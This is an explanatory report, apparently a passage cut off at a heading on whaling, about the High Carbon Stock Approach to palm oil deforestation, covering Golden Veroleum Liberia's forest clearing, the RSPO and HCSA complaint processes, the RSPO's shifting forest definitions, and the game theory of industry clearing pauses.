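These checks work only if a company submits an assessment. Golden Veroleum Liberia (GVL) cleared about a thousand hectares of forest without submitting one.

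### The clearing in Liberia

In September 2010 the Liberian government granted GVL a 65-year lease to grow oil palm on 220,000 hectares in the country's south-east. GVL belongs to the Verdant Fund, whose sole investor is GAR. The fund is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to Friends of the Earth's *Impacted Communities and Civil Society Groups File Complaint with Liberian Government*.

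As a member of HCSA, GAR had to apply the method in its own operations, supply chains and investments, whatever the size of its stake. Where it could not yet do so, it had to halt all clearing of potential High Carbon Stock forest. According to HCSA's *Final Grievance Report* (2021), GVL had carried out a pilot analysis in 2013 and 2014 and had its own maps, but it sent no assessment for review and went on clearing. GVL had planted 18,290 hectares and set aside 11,482 for High Conservation Value, according to its 2018 figures, but it had set aside none as High Carbon Stock forest.

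Three campaign groups complained to HCSA on 2 July 2018: the Sustainable Development Institute in Liberia, Milieudefensie in the Netherlands and Friends of the Earth in the United States. They had mapped a sample area of 1,180 hectares in Sinoe County, using handheld GPS devices and satellite images, and compared their results with GVL's 2014 maps. They counted 380 hectares of cleared forest. Of this, 268 hectares lay in high priority patches, which a company must keep, and 66 lay within 200 metres of one. GVL might have been allowed to clear the other 46 in exchange for restoring forest elsewhere.

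HCSA had no complaints procedure at the time and had to write one. A year later it appointed a panel of three, one of whom stepped down that December. The complaint concerned eleven areas where GVL had agreements with communities. The panel had time to study only the forest clearing in one area and the treatment of villagers in another. It worked from documents and satellite images and visited neither area.

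At the panel's request, HCSA hired the consultancy Ata Marie to compare satellite images from January 2015, March 2018 and December 2018. Ata Marie had no approved forest map, so it classified the vegetation itself. It found that 1,033 hectares of potential High Carbon Stock forest had been lost, 955 of them from high priority patches.

All but 11 hectares of this was young regenerating forest, the class just above scrub. The consultants warned that the two formed a mosaic of small patches, that the boundary between them might be unreliable, and that someone should check it on the ground. The exact area is therefore uncertain, but even if half of what was classed as young forest was scrub, GVL would still have cleared more than 500 hectares of forest. GVL and GAR had also told HCSA in July 2018 that such clearing had taken place, without giving details.

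The campaigners also alleged that GVL had cleared or broken up 320 hectares of High Conservation Value land, including chimpanzee habitat. The panel could not verify this, partly because the maps in a 2014 assessment for GVL were distorted. They also had confusing colours and unexplained abbreviations, and left out some areas that the text marked for protection. At least one block had lost young forest or scrub since the assessment, which had called for a wildlife survey there because of signs of chimpanzees.

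Daemeter, the consultancy that carried out that assessment, later prepared the combined manual with another firm, Proforest, which now advises GVL on restoration. These links suggest that the pool of experts is small and that the people who write the rules, apply them and repair the damage often know one another, though they do not prove that either firm was biased.

### What the signatures concealed

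Liberian villagers began complaining to the RSPO about Golden Veroleum Liberia (GVL) in October 2012. In April 2017, an independent team spent twelve days in Liberia for the RSPO and drew on nearly 30,000 documents. The RSPO's *Complaints Panel's decision on the Golden Veroleum Liberia's (GVL) Complaints* (2018) upheld the main allegations about consent.

In Butaw district, villagers had signed a new agreement with GVL. Many did so to free people who faced charges after a riot in 2015, or because GVL had promised to rehire 900 workers it had dismissed after the complaint. The authorities had also told them they had to sign. Villagers, including some who had helped negotiate the agreement, knew very little about its contents.

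In Tarjuowon, another district, GVL had asked people to sign statements that they had no claim to land before it finished mapping who used the land. It had left out the Blogbo, a community displaced by Liberia's civil war, who said about 2,000 hectares were theirs by custom. GVL put the customary land in that whole area at 74 hectares. It was also preparing to build a palm oil mill on a hill the Blogbo consider sacred.

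The RSPO told GVL to stop work on the disputed land, map it again with the villagers, and renegotiate the agreements. GVL appealed, lost, and withdrew from the RSPO in July 2018, but later rejoined. Friends of the Earth's *Palm Oil Company Golden Veroleum Liberia's Departs from RSPO* reports that GVL's contract with the Liberian government required it to follow RSPO principles, so leaving did not release it from them.

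HCSA's panel agreed with the RSPO about Butaw. It concluded that GVL had developed 2,582 hectares there in 2011 and 2012 without proper consent, and had still not put this right. The paperwork from Butaw included a signed agreement, but the investigators had to talk to the people who signed it to learn why they had done so.

### Orders, and what came of them

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | Villagers' complaint reaches the RSPO |
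| February 2018 | RSPO panel upholds it and orders GVL to stop work on disputed land |
| July 2018 | Campaign groups complain to HCSA |
| February 2021 | HCSA publishes its findings |
| June 2022 | HCSA completes a framework for GVL's plan of repairs |
| January 2023 | GAR's membership of HCSA ends |
| June 2025 | RSPO ends its monitoring and lifts the stop-work order |
| April 2026 | Complaint to Liberia's Environmental Protection Agency |

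HCSA's executive committee ordered GVL to complete an assessment based on the land cover of March 2015, just before the first toolkit came into use, and to have it reviewed. Using this date prevents GVL from benefiting from any forest it cleared between then and the assessment. It also excludes everything the company cleared before that date, including the land in Butaw.

GVL could not develop any more land until local people had accepted a land use plan. GAR had to submit a timetable for the repairs, with progress reports from independent third parties. The companies also had to adopt a policy against retaliation towards villagers. The committee did not say how many hectares GVL should restore. HCSA had not yet written guidance on repairing this kind of damage and did not publish any until March 2022.

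The two sides disagree about what has happened since. In a commentary republished by Mongabay as *Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil must halt Liberian palm oil company's abuses*, Gaurav Madan of Friends of the Earth cites campaign groups' finding that GVL and GAR had restored no forest after four years. According to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), GVL responded to the 2026 complaint by saying that restoration, conservation and compensation were under way, that it had begun no new land development since the RSPO lifted its order, and that it was open to independent checks. The reported reply gave no figure for restored forest. Community leaders had just accused GVL of clearing new areas, allAfrica reports.

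The RSPO's decision to lift the order is hard to reconcile with HCSA's conditions. Williams (2025) wrote on behalf of Liberian civil society groups, in *Request to Revert Final Directive and Closure on Pre-CAP/2012/09/PR*, that GVL still had no land use plan of the kind HCSA required. HCSA questioned the decision in a letter to the RSPO in July 2025. Three months later, 71 organisations used the Sustainable Development Institute's *Public Letter to Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil* (2025) to ask the RSPO to reverse the decision.

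### The company's case for a single process

GAR accepted HCSA's findings in February 2021. Mongabay's *Review finds palm oil firm Golden Veroleum cleared carbon-rich Liberian forests* (2021) quotes GAR as saying there had been "no attempt to hide or deny the clearance". GAR also said that GVL would not clear more land until it had a plan for HCSA to review. GVL maintained that it was already carrying out many of the measures. Golden Veroleum Liberia's *RSPO Annual Communication of Progress 2023* attributes the delay in its certification partly to the time all the parties took to agree on independent facilitators. HCSA's panel noted that GVL had paid for a school extension and teachers' housing in Butaw, worth $120,000.

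GAR mainly argued that one company should not have to answer to two bodies for the same events. Its sustainability chief, Anita Neville, said in Eco-Business' *Two more palm oil giants quit no-deforestation initiative HCSA* that the RSPO complaint had come first and should take precedence. She added that GAR would still require GVL to satisfy both bodies. She later told Mongabay (2024) that GAR no longer needed to belong to HCSA because the RSPO had adopted HCSA's toolkit in its standard.

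HCSA's own panel found that HCSA's and the RSPO's demands overlapped substantially, and advised GVL to combine the social studies. Villagers also gain little from telling the same story to a second panel. But the RSPO's findings in 2018 mainly concerned consent and land claims, whereas HCSA measured the loss of forest. When the RSPO closed its case, HCSA could still point out that its own conditions remained unmet. A single process would have left no second body to object.

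HCSA's objection had little force, however, because its procedure treated a failure to carry out the repairs as a breach of membership requirements, and the company had already left. The committee decided in March 2023 to keep following the case with information from the complainants, the RSPO and others, but HCSA now lists the case's status as "Member Resignation".

### Why Greenpeace broke with its partner

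Greenpeace had worked with GAR on the method from the start. In Greenpeace's *GAR Golden Agri Resources backs away from its commitment to No Deforestation* (2023), its adviser Grant Rosoman says it ended the collaboration because of the clearing in Liberia, slowing progress on GAR's promises and a lack of transparency. Eco-Business dates the break to 2018. HCSA did not publish the figure of about 1,000 hectares until 2021, so it can't have prompted the break, but GAR had admitted in July 2018 that GVL had cleared protected forest.

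Greenpeace had already ended its work with another part of the group that May. Its analysts found that two Indonesian concessions linked to Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) and its parent, Sinar Mas, had lost almost 8,000 hectares of forest and peatland since 2013. Environmental Paper Network's *Greenpeace ends all engagement with APP/Sinar Mas over links to deforestation* reports that the group gave no credible response.

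Part of the dispute was over who controlled the land. Sinar Mas described some of its suppliers as independent, and Greenpeace's checks before the partnership had missed their extensive links to the group, according to Associated Press' *Greenpeace* (2018). A promise that covers every company a group controls is hard to enforce when outsiders can't tell which companies those are. In Liberia, too, HCSA had to establish GAR's connection to GVL before it could hold GAR responsible.

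### Does forest stay standing once it is set aside?

By March 2019, assessors had identified 575,000 hectares of forest for conservation. This figure is based on maps at the time of each assessment and does not show how much of the forest was still standing years later.

A company can lose protected forest without clearing any itself. In Kapuas Hulu, in Indonesian Borneo, villagers who resented a conservation zone cleared part of it and planted rubber. Loggers and miners may also move in, especially where plantation roads make the forest easier to reach. The method's social requirements cover managing and monitoring conservation areas, but a company has to pay for this work for as long as the forest stands, without earning any income from it.

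In Indonesia, the state can also take the land. As passed in 2014, the Plantation Law gave companies six years from receiving their land rights to cultivate all the land on which crops could technically grow, and it let the state take over whatever they left uncultivated. Forested land with flat mineral soil is suitable for crops, so officials could treat a conservation area there as idle land and give it to another grower, who might not have promised to protect it.

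At 19 percent, the average share of such forest in HCSA's 2019 figures, a 15,000-hectare concession could have 2,850 hectares exposed in this way. In its forest policy of February 2011, GAR asked the government for a land swap process. Without one, a company that keeps its commitment may lose the forest and its power to protect it.

### What can an outsider check?

Anyone can look for lost tree cover in public satellite data. HCSA's panel used maps from Global Forest Watch, a free website, for part of its work. But an image of newly bare ground does not show whether a company cleared protected forest or scrub it was entitled to plant. An outsider needs the boundaries of the protected patches to tell, which is why Greenpeace has asked GAR to publish maps of the forest in its concessions.

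Patch analysis is the easiest part to repeat because it consists largely of measuring areas and distances. Someone with the digital forest map can redo it without visiting the site. The boundary between scrub and young forest is harder to check. An outsider can compare it with older images and the assessors' plot data, but nobody can measure the trees after a company has cleared the land.

Most of this material goes to the reviewers rather than the public. In the Liberian case, HCSA required both sides to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing its draft findings. GAR and GVL signed, but the complainants refused because the agreement would have barred the affected communities from reading the report. The communities, who knew the land best, therefore had no chance to correct the findings before HCSA reached its decision.

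Company disclosures also tend to be about intentions. SPOTT, a project of the conservation charity ZSL, rates palm oil companies on what they disclose. SPOTT's *Golden Veroleum (Liberia) Inc (GVL)* (2025) gave the company 70 percent for its policies and 21 percent for its practices. Of the 58 points available for practice, GVL earned 7.3 from its own reports, 5 from external sources and none from certification.

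Consent is the hardest part to check from a distance, as the agreement in Butaw showed. An investigator has to visit the villages, speak to people without the company present and find out whether they felt able to refuse. Ownership can be just as hard to establish when the parent company controls the land through a fund or a nominally independent supplier. A buyer who cannot investigate consent or ownership has to trust the company or rely on villagers and campaigners to report problems.

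## Who decides the definition now?

On 15 November 2018, members of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) voted to make the High Carbon Stock Approach (HCSA) a condition of certification. Until then, companies followed the method because they had promised a customer they would or because they belonged to the membership body, also called HCSA. The RSPO certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil, according to Dialogue Earth, so the vote greatly extended the method's reach. It also meant that the membership body wrote the toolkit while the RSPO decided whether its growers had to use it.

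The 2018 standard defined High Carbon Stock (HCS) forest as forest identified with the HCSA toolkit and gave no description of its own. Growers could not clear such forest after the date of the vote, and they needed a combined assessment of HCS forest and High Conservation Values before any new clearing. The RSPO kept its earlier cut-off date of November 2005 for primary forest and High Conservation Value areas.

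### The companies leave

Wilmar, the world's largest palm oil trader, resigned from HCSA in 2020 after six years as a member. Eco-Business' *Palm oil giant Wilmar quits High Carbon Stock Approach citing governance issues* traces the dispute to 2017, when Wilmar became co-chair alongside Greenpeace. Greenpeace objected that Wilmar was not applying the method throughout its supply chain, which HCSA required of its members, and Wilmar stepped down as co-chair the next year.

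Wilmar complained that Greenpeace had not used the proper grievance process, and that HCSA had left the objection unresolved and then extended it to all growers. Wilmar also said that HCSA was in deficit and had no treasurer. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace replied that the review was days from completion and that independent auditors checked the accounts. In his view, Wilmar left because it did not want to be held to its promises.

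Greenpeace was campaigning against Wilmar while co-chairing the body reviewing Wilmar's conduct, so the company had some reason to complain about governance. But resigning also ended Wilmar's duty to tell HCSA where the High Carbon Stock forest in its supply chain was. Rosoman's suspicion that this was the motive is therefore plausible, though he could not show it.

Sime Darby Plantation, the largest seller of certified palm oil, left in the same year and blamed budget cuts during the Covid-19 pandemic. By early 2023, Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) and IOI had also left. GAR told Eco-Business that HCSA's focus in enforcing its guidance had shifted, and that its role overlapped unnecessarily with the RSPO's. At the time, HCSA was still pursuing the complaint about forest clearing in Liberia. Rosoman thought GAR was avoiding its duty to report on its progress.

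IOI gave Eco-Business no reason for resigning, but Rosoman suspected that the company disliked HCSA's reporting requirements. Nestlé, whose sourcing guidelines had started the search for a definition in 2010, also resigned.

Wilmar and GAR both said they would keep using the method. GAR pointed out that the two companies had pushed to make it central to an industry plan launched at the UN climate talks in November 2022. Rosoman welcomed Wilmar's promise but said the toolkit "doesn't work by itself", because members had to develop it, check its quality and submit to monitoring. A company outside HCSA could apply every step correctly, but it no longer had to show HCSA that it had.

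The smallholders' union SPKS left too, and its adviser Aida Greenbury, a founding member of HCSA, stepped down from the board of the foundation that funded HCSA, as Eco-Business' *Aida Greenbury steps down from HCSA Foundation board* reports.

GAR later argued that the RSPO's standard made HCSA membership unnecessary. The argument was reasonable as long as the RSPO kept the toolkit in that standard.

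### The carbon comparison of 2024

On 13 November 2024, the RSPO adopted its next standard, whose new definition of High Carbon Stock forest did not mention the toolkit (RSPO, 2024). Under this definition, forest qualified if clearing it would lose more carbon, above and below ground, than the new development area could gain over one planting cycle, which is about 25 years for oil palm. The full wording, which Mongabay published before the vote, counted carbon gains on "set-aside and non-planted areas" as well as in the palms.

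The following figures are illustrative. A company wants to clear 600 hectares of young forest holding 45 tonnes of carbon per hectare (tC/ha). The palms it plants there would gain 40 tC/ha over the cycle. It will leave another 400 hectares unplanted, where regrowing vegetation would gain 20 tC/ha.

| | Counting palms only (tC) | Counting set-aside land too (tC) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon lost by clearing 600 ha | 27,000 | 27,000 |
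| Gain in the palms | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Gain on 400 ha of set-aside land | – | 8,000 |
| **Total gain** | **24,000** | **32,000** |
| Is the 600 ha High Carbon Stock forest? | Yes | No |

The forest is the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the land beside it. The company would need only 150 of the 400 hectares of set-aside land to make up the palms' 3,000-tonne shortfall.

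More generally, forest escapes protection if its carbon per hectare is no more than

*P* + *r* × *G*

where *P* is the palms' gain per hectare, *G* is the gain per hectare of set-aside land, and *r* is the number of hectares set aside for each hectare cleared. With the figures above, *r* is two-thirds and the limit is about 53 tC/ha. If the company set aside as much land as it cleared, the limit would be 60 tC/ha, the average for young regenerating forest in GAR's Kalimantan inventory. With three hectares set aside for each one cleared, it would be 100. The definition therefore had no fixed threshold, and a company with a lot of unplantable land could clear denser forest than its neighbour.

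Rosoman told Mongabay his main worry was that a company might count regrowth on peat or fragile soil, where other rules already barred it from planting, to justify clearing forest elsewhere. HCS+ had proposed a similar balance, but with a ceiling of 75 tC/ha and checks on the growth being counted. The RSPO's definition included neither safeguard.

The wording was also unclear about how to count the carbon that palms gain. The studies behind the original 35-tonne threshold used the average carbon in a plantation over the whole cycle. If palms gain carbon at a steady rate, they hold twice that average just before felling. In the example, a company that used the final amount could claim 80 tC/ha instead of 40 and clear the 600 hectares without counting any set-aside land.

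The definition was also circular. A company had to know which land it would set aside before it could do the calculation, but one purpose of identifying High Carbon Stock forest is to make that decision.

### Did the manual make the definition harmless?

In the weeks before the vote, Greenpeace (2024) said the RSPO had dropped a "hard-won definition" and "perversely" based the new one on the carbon that oil palms might accumulate. Gemma Tillack of Rainforest Action Network told Mongabay that the comparison ignored what a forest does for wildlife, water and local culture. Her organisation added that the comparison left out methane, nitrous oxide and emissions from processing the oil, so it would exaggerate the climate benefit of plantations.

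Campaigners had made much the same argument against HCS+. It is just as strong here, because the RSPO was using the definition to decide what counted as deforestation.

The RSPO (2024) replied to Greenpeace on 25 October that the new definition used carbon storage as a proxy, and that growers still had to follow the combined assessment manual, which includes the main parts of the toolkit. Its chief executive, Joseph D'Cruz, told Mongabay that nothing in the standard reduced the duty to conserve High Carbon Stock forest, and that critics should read the definition together with the other requirements. Kamal Seth of WWF, which sat on the group steering the review, agreed that the standard still covered it and that the cut-off dates had not changed.

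The RSPO's answer is somewhat persuasive. Before new clearing, a grower had to show that a licensed assessor had carried out a combined assessment using the manual. An assessor who followed the manual would have sorted the vegetation into the same classes as before and mapped the 600 hectares in the example as forest to keep.

The RSPO treats its list of definitions as binding, along with the requirements that use them, so a grower could still have argued that the assessor's map included land that was not High Carbon Stock forest under the RSPO's own definition. An auditor would have had no clear rule for choosing between the map and the definition. Rosoman called this a "direct internal contradiction", and he was right about the text. D'Cruz said that the RSPO had asked auditors whether anyone could read the draft as a weaker standard, but Mongabay does not report their answers.

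The two sides also disagreed about why the RSPO had changed the wording. Rosoman suspected that some growers, particularly in Latin America, disliked depending on a toolkit that ruled out deforestation and was outside the RSPO's control. D'Cruz denied that the change weakened the standard and said it balanced technical rigour with what growers needed.

The drafters may have been reluctant to name the toolkit for a less hostile reason. Under one of the RSPO's drafting rules, its criteria and indicators should not refer to another organisation's tools unless a formal agreement covers their use. That can't be the whole reason, though, because the rule does not mention definitions and the same standard names the combined manual.

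### A definition that no plantation audit used

The 2024 standard was due to take effect on 13 November 2025. Eight days earlier, RSPO members voted by a majority of 58.94 percent to postpone it for plantations until 31 May 2026 (RSPO, *Postponement of Mandatory Entry into Force*, 2025). According to the resolution, published before the meeting (RSPO, 2025), important documents were missing and too few lead auditors were trained to apply the new rules.

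The RSPO (2026) then told certification bodies to use the 2018 standard for every plantation audit that began by 31 May, and the new one from 1 June. An RSPO committee had already replaced the carbon comparison in January 2026 with a definition much like the one from 2018: forests that assessors have identified using version 2.0 of the HCSA toolkit. The change appeared in an update of the standard dated 16 February.

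Therefore, no plantation audit under these rules can have used the carbon comparison. This is consistent with Control Union's *RSPO P&C Certification Rules* (2026), which the certification body issued in March for its audits under the 2018 standard. The rules describe High Carbon Stock as a "classification approach" for identifying and protecting forest and do not mention a carbon balance.

Small farmers may have been a brief exception. Their separate standard was not postponed and has applied to audits since 13 November 2025. The RSPO keeps the definitions in the two standards consistent, so the smallholder rules may have included the carbon comparison for about two months. It probably had little effect, because a simplified procedure for protecting forest on small farms had not yet been written.

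The RSPO said it made the reversal for "clarity and alignment with the intention" of its rules on forest clearing. This explanation gives some support to Greenpeace's claim that the definition had not matched the rules. The RSPO can reply that the rules had always required the manual, and that it corrected the wording before it could harm any forest.

The RSPO's full membership had adopted the carbon comparison at a general assembly, but the comparison was replaced without another vote of the members. The RSPO's working group on biodiversity and High Conservation Values approved the replacement, and the standards committee passed it as a "procedural update", which the 2024 standard allows when its wording causes problems. This update restored a stricter rule, but a committee could presumably loosen a definition in the same way.

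Companies that had left HCSA had seats in that working group. RSPO's *BHCVWG Minutes of Meeting 5 Feb 2025* (2025) lists fifteen members and alternates as present. Nine came from palm oil growers and traders, including GAR, Wilmar and SD Guthrie, the new name of Sime Darby Plantation. The other six came from conservation and rights groups, including the Forest Peoples Programme. HCSA was not on the list. HCSA's representative had attended the group's previous meeting, in November 2024, as an invited expert, according to RSPO's *BHCVWG Minutes of Meeting 10 Nov 2024* (2024).

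GAR and Wilmar had therefore given up their say in writing the toolkit but kept a say in whether the RSPO required it. The working group still restored the toolkit, which is some evidence against Greenpeace's fear that these companies wanted to get rid of it, although the 2025 attendance list does not show how anyone voted in 2026.

### What the RSPO's rule still allows

Greenpeace also objected that the RSPO can certify land where a company has cleared forest since 2018, and restoring the definition did not resolve that objection. A grower that clears land without the required assessment must commission a study of old satellite images to work out what it destroyed, then enter the RSPO's Remediation and Compensation Procedure. Once the RSPO approves the case, the plantation can be certified.

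Compensation can mean restoring land, planting trees elsewhere or paying towards a protected area, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *The RSPO's Rules on Deforestation, Legality and Traceability* (2025). The amount depends on the vegetation and when the company cleared it. Dialogue Earth puts the usual requirement at about a seventh of the cleared area. At that rate, a company that cleared the 600 hectares in the example without an assessment would have to restore about 86. Rosoman argued that the profit from the new plantation could easily exceed the cost of restoring so little land.

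D'Cruz replied that the procedure does not permit deforestation, and that it makes companies repair damage they have already done. Some companies also inherit violations when they buy plantations that someone else cleared. Expelling every such grower would leave the RSPO with no influence over the land.

This would be a better defence if companies completed the repairs. A review in 2020 found more than a million hectares of clearing that broke the rules, and no evidence of work on the ground in about 98 percent of cases. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that by March 2025, 129 of the RSPO's 165 grower members had to submit compensation plans. A strict definition of forest can have little effect if the penalty for ignoring it is small and comes years late.

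Auditors also have limited time to look for violations. Control Union suggests nine person-days on site for a mill with one estate, and a minimum of one day to review a planned new planting. In that time, they have to interview villagers and check compliance with many other requirements. They can confirm that an assessment exists and that a licensed assessor did it, but they can't repeat the forest survey.

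### One patch under four definitions

Both the RSPO's and the European Union's definitions of forest matter to growers. Oil sold in the EU will also have to meet the EU Deforestation Regulation, which uses its own definition and gives HCSA no role.

Article 2 of the regulation takes its thresholds from the forest definition of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Poynton and GAR's staff had rejected that definition in 2010 as far too broad for a concession. Oil palm plantations do not count as forest because they are agricultural land.

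The next table compares two patches of naturally regrowing forest, each with 45 tC/ha and a canopy well above the FAO's minimum. One is the 600-hectare block from the earlier example. If it is square, about 500 hectares lie more than 100 metres from its edge, which makes it high priority under the toolkit. The other is an isolated 25-hectare square in a landscape that is 45 percent forest. Neither has peat, High Conservation Values or a community claim.

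| Definition | 600 ha block | Isolated 25 ha patch |
|---|---|---|
| HCSA toolkit | Keep | May clear or trade |
| HCS+ (2015) | May clear if the development is carbon neutral and benefits local people | Same |
| RSPO text of November 2024 | Depends on the set-aside land counted | Depends on the set-aside land counted |
| RSPO text since January 2026 | Keep | May clear or trade |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | Forest; no sale in the EU if cleared after 31 December 2020 | Forest; no sale in the EU if cleared after 31 December 2020 |

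The two RSPO rows are based only on the wording of the definitions. If the manual had taken precedence over the definition in 2024, it would have given the same result as the toolkit.

The EU law is the strictest for the small patch. A grower could follow the toolkit exactly, clear the 25 hectares in exchange for restoring a larger area, and keep its RSPO certificate. But it could not sell the oil from those 25 hectares in the EU, because the law does not allow restoration to offset clearing. Each plot's eligibility depends on whether there was forest on it at the end of 2020.

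The EU's definition of forest may also be stricter about scrub, which the toolkit lets companies clear for planting. Scrub may count as forest if young trees cover more than 10 percent of the ground and could grow past five metres. A company that relied on its High Carbon Stock map to prove that its palm oil was deforestation-free might therefore be wrong about some of its land.

On other land the toolkit protects more than the EU's rules do. It keeps companies off peat whatever grows there, but a peat swamp with only low bushes may not count as forest under the EU's thresholds. The EU's cut-off date is two years later than the RSPO's. If a company cleared the 600-hectare block in 2019, the EU's ban would not apply to the oil, but the company would owe compensation for breaking the RSPO's rule. If it cleared the block in 2022, compensation could still lead to an RSPO certificate, but the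 oil would be illegal to sell in the EU.

Under the toolkit, farmers' fallows stay out of the company's conservation area unless the villagers agree otherwise. Under the EU law, a fallow that farmers will plant again probably counts as agricultural land, however tall its trees have grown.

The law also requires buyers to know which plots their oil came from. Mass balance, one of the RSPO's systems, lets a certified mill mix oil from certified and uncertified land and sell the amount that came from certified land as certified. The Environmental Investigation Agency notes that the EU does not accept this mixing, because some of the oil could come from deforested land.

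The EU has twice delayed these rules, which were due to apply from December 2024. It first postponed them by a year, then in December 2025 moved the start to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. As of early December 2026, no importer had been required to comply.

### The end of the membership body

When GAR and IOI left, Rosoman told Eco-Business that he was not worried about HCSA's future "for now". Members came and went, he said, and HCSA was moving to a business model that relied less on their fees. Three years later, on 14 May 2026, HCSA announced that it was passing the smallholder toolkit to an Indonesian farmers' foundation and preparing to "conclude its operations as a membership body". It gave no reason for closing.

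One possible cause is the loss of several large growers, and presumably of their fees. Another is the RSPO's adoption of the toolkit, because a grower that already had to use it for RSPO certification had less reason to also pay for membership of the organisation that maintained it.

HCSA named a new owner for the smallholder toolkit but not for the main one. The most likely candidate to own the main toolkit is the HCV Network, formerly the HCV Resource Network. The companies and campaigners who ended the HCS+ dispute in 2016 intended a "functional and institutional integration" of the two bodies, according to Sustainable Brands' *CPG Giants, NGOs, Traders Agree on Unifying Definition of 'No Deforestation'*. HCV Network's *EIA report on weak assessments and audits in RSPO* describes a five-year cooperation agreement that the two signed in September 2020.

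The network already licenses the lead assessors and reviews their reports. The RSPO also plans to write a new guide with the network on which assessments a grower needs for land cleared at different dates, and to leave the network in charge of the finished document. But none of this transfers the toolkit to the network, and HCSA's announcement in May did not mention a transfer.

For now, the RSPO's definition does not depend on who owns the toolkit. It refers to version 2.0, from May 2017, so a new owner could not change what certified growers must protect by publishing version 3.0 unless the RSPO adopted it. This protects the definition against a careless or hostile successor, but it also ties the industry to a text with known gaps. HCSA dealt with some of these gaps, such as how to map land under shifting cultivation, in its advice notes. Someone will have to answer the next technical question,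 and the RSPO still lists its procedure for heavily forested countries as one to be developed "at a later stage".

It is not obvious who will take over HCSA's other work. HCSA required its members to report on their High Carbon Stock forest, and it investigated complaints against them even when they held no RSPO certificate for the land. The RSPO has its own complaints system for its members. A pulp company, or a palm oil company outside the RSPO, can still promise to follow the toolkit, but once HCSA closes, villagers and campaigners will have no membership body to complain to if the company breaks that promise.

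## What does an agreed definition do for an industry pause?

In an industry pause, competitors agree to stop doing something that each could still do at a profit. A company that stops wants to know that its rivals have stopped too, and it can find out only if they all define stopping the same way. In 2010, GAR agreed to keep to a 35-tonne threshold only if its competitors did.

### A promise that depends on rivals

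Suppose two growers, A and B, sell palm oil to the same buyers, and each can either clear forest or stop. The table gives their profits in made-up units, with A's first.

| | B stops | B clears |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A clears** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two growers both stop clearing forest, they can keep selling to brands that have promised their customers no deforestation, and neither can undercut the other with oil from newly cleared land. If only one stops, the grower that keeps clearing gains land but loses those brands. The grower that stopped has to leave land idle while its rival undersells it.

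Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each grower prefers to stop if the other stops (earning 4 rather than 3) and to clear if the other clears (earning 2 rather than 0), so each grower's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping earns A an average of 4*p* and clearing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so stopping is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

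Suppose A is 90 percent sure that B will keep its word. If they share a definition of forest, A expects 3.6 from stopping and 2.9 from clearing, so it stops. If they don't, A may also see a 30 percent chance that B will interpret "forest" narrowly and, in good faith, clear the kind of land A is leaving alone. The chance that B stops is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, and A expects to do slightly better by clearing. B can reason the same way about A, so both may clear even though both meant to keep their promises.

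Small doubts matter more when there are more companies. If A needs five rivals to stop and is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five stop is 77 percent. If each rival also has a 5 percent chance of using a narrower definition, that chance falls to 60 percent, below the two-thirds that A needs.

A definition can't solve every problem of this kind. If clearing alone earned 5 instead of 3, each grower would do better by clearing no matter what the other did, and even a perfectly clear promise would not stop them. GAR's condition fits the assurance game, but a company that privately hoped to clear while its rivals held back might have set the same condition. Buyers can change the payoffs by dropping suppliers that clear. If that lowers the payoff from clearing alone by 2, it falls from 5 to 3 and the growers are back in the assurance game.

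### What buyers and outsiders can do with it

To drop a supplier for clearing forest, a buyer has to be able to show that the supplier cleared it. A buyer whose policy only rules out "deforestation" may have to argue with each supplier about whether each patch of scrub counts as forest. If the policy names a method, the buyer can ask for the assessment, compare its map with the land, and hold all its suppliers to the same rule. By September 2014, Mars, Nestlé, Colgate-Palmolive, Neste Oil and Unilever referred to the High Carbon Stock method in their sourcing policies, according to the HCS Approach Steering Group.

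Outsiders need the definition to tell a breach from permitted clearing. In Liberia, campaign groups could accuse Golden Veroleum of clearing high priority forest, not just of cutting down trees, because the method defined that category. Competitors also watch each other. If company A sees bare ground on company B's concession and can't tell whether B cleared forest or scrub, it may decide that the pause is over and start clearing, even if B cleared only scrub.

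A written definition also makes it harder to change a promise's meaning unnoticed. When the RSPO rewrote its definition in 2024, Greenpeace could compare the old and new wording, but the old text did not prevent the change. How long a definition lasts depends on who can amend it and how many votes they need.

### Pausing before anyone has settled the line

In the palm oil industry, companies promised "no deforestation" before there was an agreed definition of which forest could not be cleared. Rosoman (2018) dates the first corporate commitments to 2009, the first trials of the method to 2011 and 2012, and its governing body to 2014. For several years, companies could sincerely claim to be keeping their promise while its meaning was still being negotiated.

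The seven companies that met in Singapore in August 2014 agreed to halt all clearing for plantations until their assessments and protection plans were ready. Such a standstill is a temporary rule, broader and cruder than the eventual one. Nobody had to decide whether regrowth with 45 tonnes of carbon per hectare was forest, because any new clearing for a plantation broke the agreement. An ordinary satellite image would show most breaches.

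A standstill also removes the incentive to clear disputed land before a rule protects it, and makes delay costly for the companies. For example, without a standstill, a company with a 10,000-hectare concession, half of it scrub and open land, could keep planting while the argument about forest continued. Under a standstill, it could plant nothing until it finished the assessment, after which it could plant about 5,000 hectares. A company in a hurry may, however, prefer a quick assessment to a careful one.

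That September, the five growers behind HCS+ announced a halt to clearing that would last until their year-long study had set a threshold, according to Eco-Business' *Palm oil giants announce deforestation moratorium*. The halt covered only "potential" High Carbon Stock areas, so it was harder to check than the Singapore version, which also covered scrub.

HCSA used a standstill again in 2018, for its "legacy cases" in high forest cover landscapes. Any clearing during the application disqualified the company from the permission it was seeking.

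### Three other restraints

Governments have drawn such lines in other fields, and each of the three below depends on a different kind of fact.

| Restraint | What it rules out | What the line depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium, from the 1985/86 season | Killing whales for commercial purposes | The purpose of the hunt |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974 | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons | The size of the explosion |
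| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–2017 | New federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | The expected result of an experiment |

#### Whaling

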